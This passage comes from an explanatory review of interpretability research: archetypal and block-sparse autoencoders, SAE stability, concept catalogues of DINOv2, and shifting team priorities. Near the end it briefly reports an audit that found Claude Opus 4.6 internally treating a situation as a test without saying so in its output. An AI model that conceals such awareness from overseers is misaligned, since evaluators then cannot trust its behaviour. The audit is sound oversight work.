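The identifiability benchmark is closer to what a user wants. The team built twelve sets of synthetic images. Each image was a collage of four objects, such as gems or flowers, drawn from a collection of 9 to 20. They gave each method as many concepts as there were objects and measured how well the best single concept detected each object. Averaged over the twelve sets, RA-SAE reached 94% on DINOv2 and 96% on the three other models tested, while TopK reached 81% to 83%. With 20 objects, a concept that never activated would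 already be right 80% of the time, so the gap is more impressive than it looks.

The result shows that archetypal SAEs can separate known components under favourable conditions. But nobody knows the right number of concepts for a real network, and photographs do not consist of four separate objects.

### A shared starting point

Brzozowski and Chung traced much of Archetypal SAE's stability to the way training begins. The published method initially sets each dictionary entry to one of the cluster centres, which are the same in every run. Two runs therefore begin with identical dictionaries, while two ordinary SAEs begin with unrelated ones. Comparing the stability of the two methods therefore doesn't show whether the archetypal constraint would lead runs with different starting dictionaries to similar final ones.

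To separate the two effects, they gave an ordinary TopK SAE the same cluster centres as its starting dictionary. They used the example notebook that Fel's team had released, which analyses DINOv2 activations for images of rabbits. The average distance between runs, where 0 means identical dictionaries, was 0.43 for an ordinary SAE with a random start, 0.24 for the archetypal SAE, and 0.07 for the ordinary SAE that started from the centres. The last also explained more of the variance than the archetypal SAE, 57% against 54%. The order for stability was the same on Pythia-160M, but the archetypal constraint reduced accuracy much more there. The archetypal SAE explained 76% of the variance, against 91% for the ordinary SAE with the shared start.

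They also ran the reverse test on Pythia and gave archetypal SAEs random starting dictionaries. The distance between runs fell from about 0.88 to 0.35 over 50 million tokens. Ordinary SAEs with random starts reached 0.17, so the archetypal constraint slowed convergence in this setting.

A second criticism is that cosine similarity can make unrelated concepts look alike. This happens if all activations share a large common component, because any two averages of them will then point in roughly the same direction. According to Fel's paper, the team standardized the activations, which would remove this component, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code. In their DINOv2 data, the average similarity between cluster centres was 0.30 before they subtracted the mean and about zero afterwards. These findings don't establish how Fel's team computed the published figures, and the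 argument about starting points holds whether or not the team standardized the activations.

The experiments are small, covering one class of images and one layer of one language model, with no search for better settings. They also do not address the plausibility and identifiability results. A next step would be to run those benchmarks on an ordinary SAE that starts from cluster centres. If it did as well as RA-SAE, there would be little reason to use the constraint.

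A shared starting point is useful for someone who only wants a repeatable analysis, but much less useful as evidence that the concepts belong to the network. Agreement between runs is informative when they could have disagreed, and fixing the starting point removes much of that possibility.

### The same dictionary can give different explanations

Even a perfectly stable dictionary would not determine which concepts are present in an image. Suppose the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and an image has activations (2, 1). We can write the activations as 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1), or as 1 × (1, 0) + 1 × (1, 1). Both are exact and use two concepts, but they describe the image differently.

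Nelson and colleagues prove that some dictionaries leave this kind of ambiguity for any encoder, and they measured how often separate runs disagree. On DINOv2, TopK dictionaries from different runs had an average similarity of 0.84, but when two SAEs processed the same image patch, the concepts active in both made up only 52% of those active in either. With 40 active concepts per SAE, that is roughly 27 in common. On Pythia the share was 40%. Two runs could therefore give a user noticeably different explanations of the same image, even though their dictionaries were much alike.

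They proposed several remedies. One allows negative strengths, so a dictionary does not need separate entries for opposite directions. Another adds a penalty that keeps concepts distinct if they tend to occur together. Combined, these raised the shared portion on DINOv2 from 52% to 59% but made reconstruction slightly worse.

A more powerful encoder, which refines its estimate over five steps, brought the figure to 99.7% on one set of synthetic data but lowered it to 36% on DINOv2. A method can therefore recover known ingredients almost perfectly and still do worse than the standard one on a real network, which is a reason for caution about Archetypal SAE's success on synthetic collages.

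Greater consistency also made little difference to how well the SAEs recovered known concepts. On a language-model benchmark that tests whether SAE entries can detect concepts chosen in advance, all four of Nelson and colleagues' variants scored between 0.906 and 0.909, and the ordinary TopK SAE scored highest.

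## What inspection of trained models shows, and the relation to language-model research

With a more repeatable dictionary, Fel could look closely at what one network had learned. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) catalogues the concepts of DINOv2. Researchers use its activations for tasks from medical imaging to robotics, but nobody had a good account of what those activations contain.

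### A dictionary of 32,000 concepts

DINOv2 is a vision transformer. It cuts an image into 256 patches and describes each with a list of 768 numbers, called a token. Five more tokens, four of them called registers, hold information about the image as a whole. The team trained an Archetypal SAE on tokens from 1.4 million images. The SAE has 32,000 concepts, uses about eight of them per token, and accounts for more than 88% of the variance in the activations.

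DINOv2 has no classes to predict, so its concepts can only be important for some further task. The team used linear probes, simple layers that compute an answer from the activations, and scored each concept by its average contribution to the probe's output. The scores therefore describe how a probe uses DINOv2. *A Holistic Approach* had proved this ranking optimal in the linear case, which includes these probes.

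Classification used the widest range of concepts, probably because its probe has the most outputs. For segmentation, which assigns every part of an image to an object, all of the top 50 concepts followed outlines, such as those of limbs, ears or a tower.

Depth estimation relied on three families of concepts, which responded to perspective lines, shadows and changes in fine texture. The team found them by altering images to remove some depth cues and keep others, for example by blurring away shadows, and recording how the 100 most relevant concepts responded. This is stronger evidence than a set of the image patches that most activate a concept, because the team changed the suspected cause and measured the effect. Some concepts responded to several cues, so the families overlap.

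Hundreds of concepts were active only on the registers, and these concepts seemed to represent motion blur, lighting or artistic style. A register doesn't correspond to any image patch, so a map of where such a concept is active in the image would be blank.

### Concepts that fire outside the object

For several ImageNet classes, including rabbit, fox and cat, one of the three most important concepts was active across much of the image but not on the animal. The team calls these "Elsewhere" concepts. Someone who saw only a map of where such a concept was active would conclude that the probe relied on the background, as the husky/wolf classifier did.

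The team masked different parts of the image and found that hiding the animal switched the concept off. The concept therefore depends on the animal, although it is active elsewhere in the image. This is possible because a transformer's layers let each patch collect information from all the others, so the token for a patch of grass can carry information about a nearby rabbit.

Location alone is misleading here, but the example doesn't simply favour concepts over attribution. The misleading picture was a concept's activation map, and masking, which is a form of attribution, corrected it. Showing people the patches that trigger the concept most would not have helped either, since those patches would contain grass.

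Fel and colleagues interpret the concept as a learned negation, meaning that the object exists but this patch is not it. The masking test supports the first half of this interpretation better than the second, because background tokens might only carry information about the photograph's main subject.

### The Minkowski Representation Hypothesis

The study began from the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that a network encodes each feature as a single direction in its activation space. In the version the team adopted, each token's representation is a sum of a few directions from a large set of nearly perpendicular ones.

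Some observations did not fit. Three concepts, marking the left, right and bottom of the image, were active across the whole dataset. Some pairs of concepts, such as white shirts and black shirts, pointed in opposite directions. Many dictionary entries also overlapped more than random directions would, but this is weak evidence about the network, because the averaging in an Archetypal SAE could itself cause this.

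The team proposed an alternative, in which the network has groups of prototype points, such as a group for animals, one for colours and one for textures. A token takes a weighted average within each of a few groups and adds the results:

x = m₁ + m₂ + … + mₛ, where mᵢ = Σⱼ zᵢⱼaᵢⱼ, zᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ zᵢⱼ = 1

Here aᵢⱼ is prototype j in group i, and zᵢⱼ is its share of the mixture. A token might be close to "rabbit" among the animals, "brown" among the colours and "fluffy" among the textures. The possible mixtures of three prototypes fill a triangle, and mixtures of more prototypes fill a larger convex shape. Adding every point of one shape to every point of another gives their Minkowski sum, hence the name. A concept is then a point or a region. Moving a token towards "rabbit" makes it more rabbit-like only until it reaches the prototype, whereas a direction has no end point.

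Part of the case for the hypothesis comes from the architecture. An attention head, the component that moves information between patches, outputs a weighted average of vectors, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. A layer then adds the outputs of several heads. Fel and colleagues prove that this produces sums of mixtures. However, the network recomputes the vectors it averages for every image, while the hypothesis needs prototypes that many images share.

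The experimental evidence is thin. In the first test, straight lines between two tokens quickly left the region where real tokens lie, while paths through neighbouring tokens stayed close to it. Those paths run through real tokens by construction, so they would stay close under almost any geometry. The straight-line result is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis, because a Minkowski sum of convex shapes is convex and so contains every straight line between its points. The result can fit if different tokens use different groups of prototypes, but other hypotheses could also explain it.

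In the second test, mixtures of only ten prototypes per image rebuilt the tokens more accurately than an SAE. But those prototypes came from the same image, while the SAE's dictionary had to serve every image. The test also used a single mixture, not a sum of several. Finally, the team sorted prototypes into clusters and found groups that tended to be active together, as the hypothesis predicts. Fel and colleagues call these results preliminary and acknowledge that other geometries could produce the same patterns.

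If the hypothesis is true, concept extraction faces a new difficulty, because one layer's activations would not determine which groups of prototypes produced them. Similarly, a regular hexagon is the Minkowski sum of two triangles but also of three line segments, so the hexagon alone doesn't show which shapes were summed. The team suggests using attention weights and earlier layers to narrow down the possibilities.

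### Doubts about single directions

Fel had raised the problem with directions in his 2025 GRETSI talk. According to Jeremy Fix's notes, *Rethinking deep vision interpretability*, Fel pointed to steering, in which a researcher adds a multiple of a concept's direction to the activations and watches the output. The output changes as expected at first, but the method fails at some point.

That failure is not decisive, because a network could encode a feature as a direction and still behave erratically at strengths that did not occur in training. A better test is whether moving the activations along a straight path between two ordinary values also fails. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* (2026), which Fel co-wrote, describes such a test on a small model that predicts images of a car in a valley. The model's activations for different car positions formed a curve. Moving along the curve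 moved the car smoothly, but straight paths between positions produced garbled images and sometimes made the car jump. The model is a toy, but the test shows that a network need not represent even a single number, such as a position, along a straight line.

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) had already shown that an SAE's design affects which concepts it can find. Fel was one of its three joint first authors. A ReLU SAE, the standard early type, switches a concept on when the activations fall on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from the rest. JumpReLU has the same restriction. TopK separates concepts by angle, and its fixed number of active entries suits concepts of equal complexity.

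They tested this on artificial clusters of points, each standing for a concept. They scored detection with F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases detected. ReLU and JumpReLU scored a perfect 1 on a cluster that a flat boundary could isolate, but at most 0.5 on one that a flat boundary couldn't isolate. In another test, each cluster varied along between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when it had more active entries than the cluster had dimensions.

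The team also built an SAE called SpaDE, which measures distances to learned prototypes and can vary the number of active entries. It scored 1 on both clusters in the first test. On DINOv2 activations for ten ImageNet classes, its best entries detected the classes more accurately than those of the other SAEs. Classes suit SpaDE well because each image belongs to exactly one. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only mutually exclusive concepts, and they do not present SpaDE as the best SAE in general.

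Fel still partly holds the older view. In February 2026 he told Lang that networks arrange features in nearly perpendicular directions, resembling a Grassmannian frame, which is a set of directions spread as evenly as possible. Four months earlier, the DINOv2 study had reported a departure from that arrangement. The two statements are compatible if the frame is a first approximation, but Fel described it in the interview with more confidence than the study supports.

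### From directions to blocks

At Goodfire, Fel turned to concepts that vary in several ways at once. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that the language model Llama 3.1 8B's activations for days of the week, temperatures and colours formed curved shapes, with similar meanings close together. They call these shapes manifolds, but acknowledge that the word is "partly convention" and "partly hope". Moving the activations from "Wednesday" to "Thursday" changed the model's word probabilities smoothly, so the shapes affect its behaviour.

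An SAE can represent such a shape in three ways. It can shatter the shape into many small pieces with one entry each, or capture it with a few entries that act together as coordinates. Dilution is in between and uses many partly overlapping entries. On artificial data the SAEs did all three, depending on how many entries could be active. On real activations they mostly showed dilution. In an example from Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, one entry responds to cold weather and another to extreme heat, but neither represents temperature as a whole.

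Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this may explain why SAEs are unstable. Two training runs could divide the same curve at different places and both describe it accurately. That would support the claim that networks have stable concepts, but weaken the case for treating a single SAE entry as one of them. It would be only part of the explanation, since Brzozowski and Chung's experiments show that the starting dictionary also affects stability.

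The team's first remedy was to find entries that tend to fire together or to exclude one another, group them, and study each group as a whole. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, instead build the groups into training. A featurizer is any method that breaks activations into parts, and theirs uses blocks of directions where an SAE uses single ones. The encoder computes b numbers for each block, measures the block's length

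‖z‖ = √(z₁² + z₂² + … + z_b²)

and keeps only the k longest blocks. The decoder rebuilds the activations from those. With b = 1, this is a kind of SAE.

Suppose a block of two directions represents a curved line at angle θ with the numbers (cos θ, sin θ). The length of this pair is 1 at every angle, so the block detects the curve whatever its orientation, and the two numbers give the orientation. An SAE that allows only non-negative strengths needs at least three directions to cover the circle that these pairs form. A user can tell from a block's length how strongly the concept is present, and from the position within the block which variant it is. Fel's team displays the position as a colour over the image, so the nose and eyes of a rabbit appear in different colours within one "face" concept.

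On artificial sums of known shapes, single blocks recovered between 93% and 97% of the variance of each shape, compared with about 53% for an SAE. The team built these data to match the method's assumptions, so the result shows that the method works when those assumptions hold.

The comparison on DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, is more informative. The team calculated how many bits are needed to describe an activation to a fixed accuracy. Blocks save bits because one label covers several directions. With 100 blocks of three, naming two active blocks takes about 12 bits, while naming six active directions out of 300 takes about 40. But a block that groups unrelated directions uses bits on unnecessary numbers, so blocks could have needed more bits overall. They needed fewer bits than the SAE at every dictionary size and sparsity level tested, and blocks of two to four directions did best.

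In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun conclude that most visual concepts have two to four dimensions. The featurizers' blocks used about three dimensions on average, even when they had room for 16. They measured this with stable rank, which divides a block's total variation by the variation along its strongest direction, so it gives little weight to weaker directions.

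Researchers have long known that InceptionV1, an older vision network, has neurons that each detect curves at particular angles. In the team's best example, a single block covered every angle. Three repeating patterns, each occupying a plane, made up 59%, 18% and 12% of the block's variation. If the first plane's two directions share its 59% equally, the stable rank is about 3.4, although the three patterns occupy six dimensions. The second pattern repeats every 180 degrees, which may explain why some curve neurons respond similarly to a curve and to the same curve rotated by 180 degrees.

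These comparisons do not show whether blocks would help people predict a model's behavior. A block also takes more effort to interpret than a single direction.

### Beside language-model research

Fel shares most of his tools with researchers who study language models. Both use SAEs, use superposition to explain why large dictionaries are needed, and test a concept by changing the activations and observing the output. Both approaches also descend from the work of Olshausen and Field, who showed in 1996 that an algorithm trained to describe natural images with few active elements learned patterns like those that cells in the visual cortex respond to.

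Fel came to SAEs through that older work. He trained with a visual neuroscientist, ran experiments with people, and often borrows remedies from classical statistics, such as archetypal analysis and block sparsity. Concepts are also easier to display in vision than in language. Anyone can look at a set of image patches, whereas language researchers often ask another language model to write a label for each SAE entry. In one Goodfire example, 23 entries together traced a curve of words that roughly rhyme with "-ore". Their labels included words beginning with "Hor", the word "correlation" and Norwegian terms, but none mentioned rhyme.

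Fel began working on language models before joining Goodfire. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025), which has Fel among its sixteen authors, applied the argument of *Projecting Assumptions* to text. An SAE treats each token, here a word or part of one, as independent of the others. But the preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance in a token's activations, and describing later tokens required more concepts. Lubana and colleagues therefore split each activation into a part predictable from the context and a part that is new, and applied sparsity only to the new part. The predictable part tracked events in stories and the structure of ambiguous sentences better than SAEs did.

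Interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have meanwhile made similar changes to their priorities. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) announced the DeepMind team's shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve directly, after an earlier post on negative results for SAEs in practical tasks. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's team used to focus on breaking models into interpretable components. It now prioritises work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as finding the causes of misbehaviour and detecting reasoning that a model does not put into words.

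This is a change of goal more than a judgment against SAEs, which Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still called "a valuable tool" in June. One competitor is the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), which trains one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Anthropic used it to audit Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model internally represented a situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. The descriptions are easy to read, but the training does not directly reward faithfulness, so the team checked its findings with other methods.

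Cammarata, who is at Goodfire and co-authored *Structuring Sparsity*, makes a more basic objection. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition and can study neurons directly. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with architectural improvements and found 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of the cases examined had one main job. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the figures depend on what counts as one job. If it holds, dictionaries become less necessary, though blocks might still show how readable neurons work together, as with the curve detectors.

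### A description short enough to read

Fel told Lang that success would mean turning a trained model's weights into a minimal description of its computation, short enough for a researcher to inspect and criticise. This is close to the goal that the DeepMind and Anthropic teams have moved away from. Catalogues of concepts supply only part of such a description, because they list what a network represents but not the steps that turn one representation into the next. Fel said he now wants to find those steps.

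Fel has one reason to expect the programs that trained models learn to be simple. Harvard CRISP's *Interpretable Artificial and Natural Intelligence* describes joint work with Fel in which a few repeated blocks of layers replaced many of a vision transformer's layers with comparable performance. This makes the program shorter, but each repeated block still contains many weights that nobody can interpret.

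Fel is pursuing this goal at Goodfire, which has a commercial interest in it. The company markets Silico, a platform for inspecting and changing models, on the page that explains block-sparse featurizers. The comparisons between blocks and SAEs come from Goodfire staff and their academic collaborators. Outside teams found important limits to both CRAFT and Archetypal SAE, so independent tests of the block method would be valuable. Goodfire has published the code needed for them.

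Fel is less sure whether findings about one network apply to the next. He told Lang that in the morning he thinks of comparative anatomy, where species differ but share a body plan, and at night he worries that researchers must start again with every new model. The evidence so far is consistent with both views. Block-sparse featurizers found multidimensional concepts in InceptionV1, DINOv3 and the image generator Stable Diffusion XL, which differ greatly in design. But the estimate of two to four dimensions comes from DINOv3 alone, and the "Elsewhere" concepts come from DINOv2.
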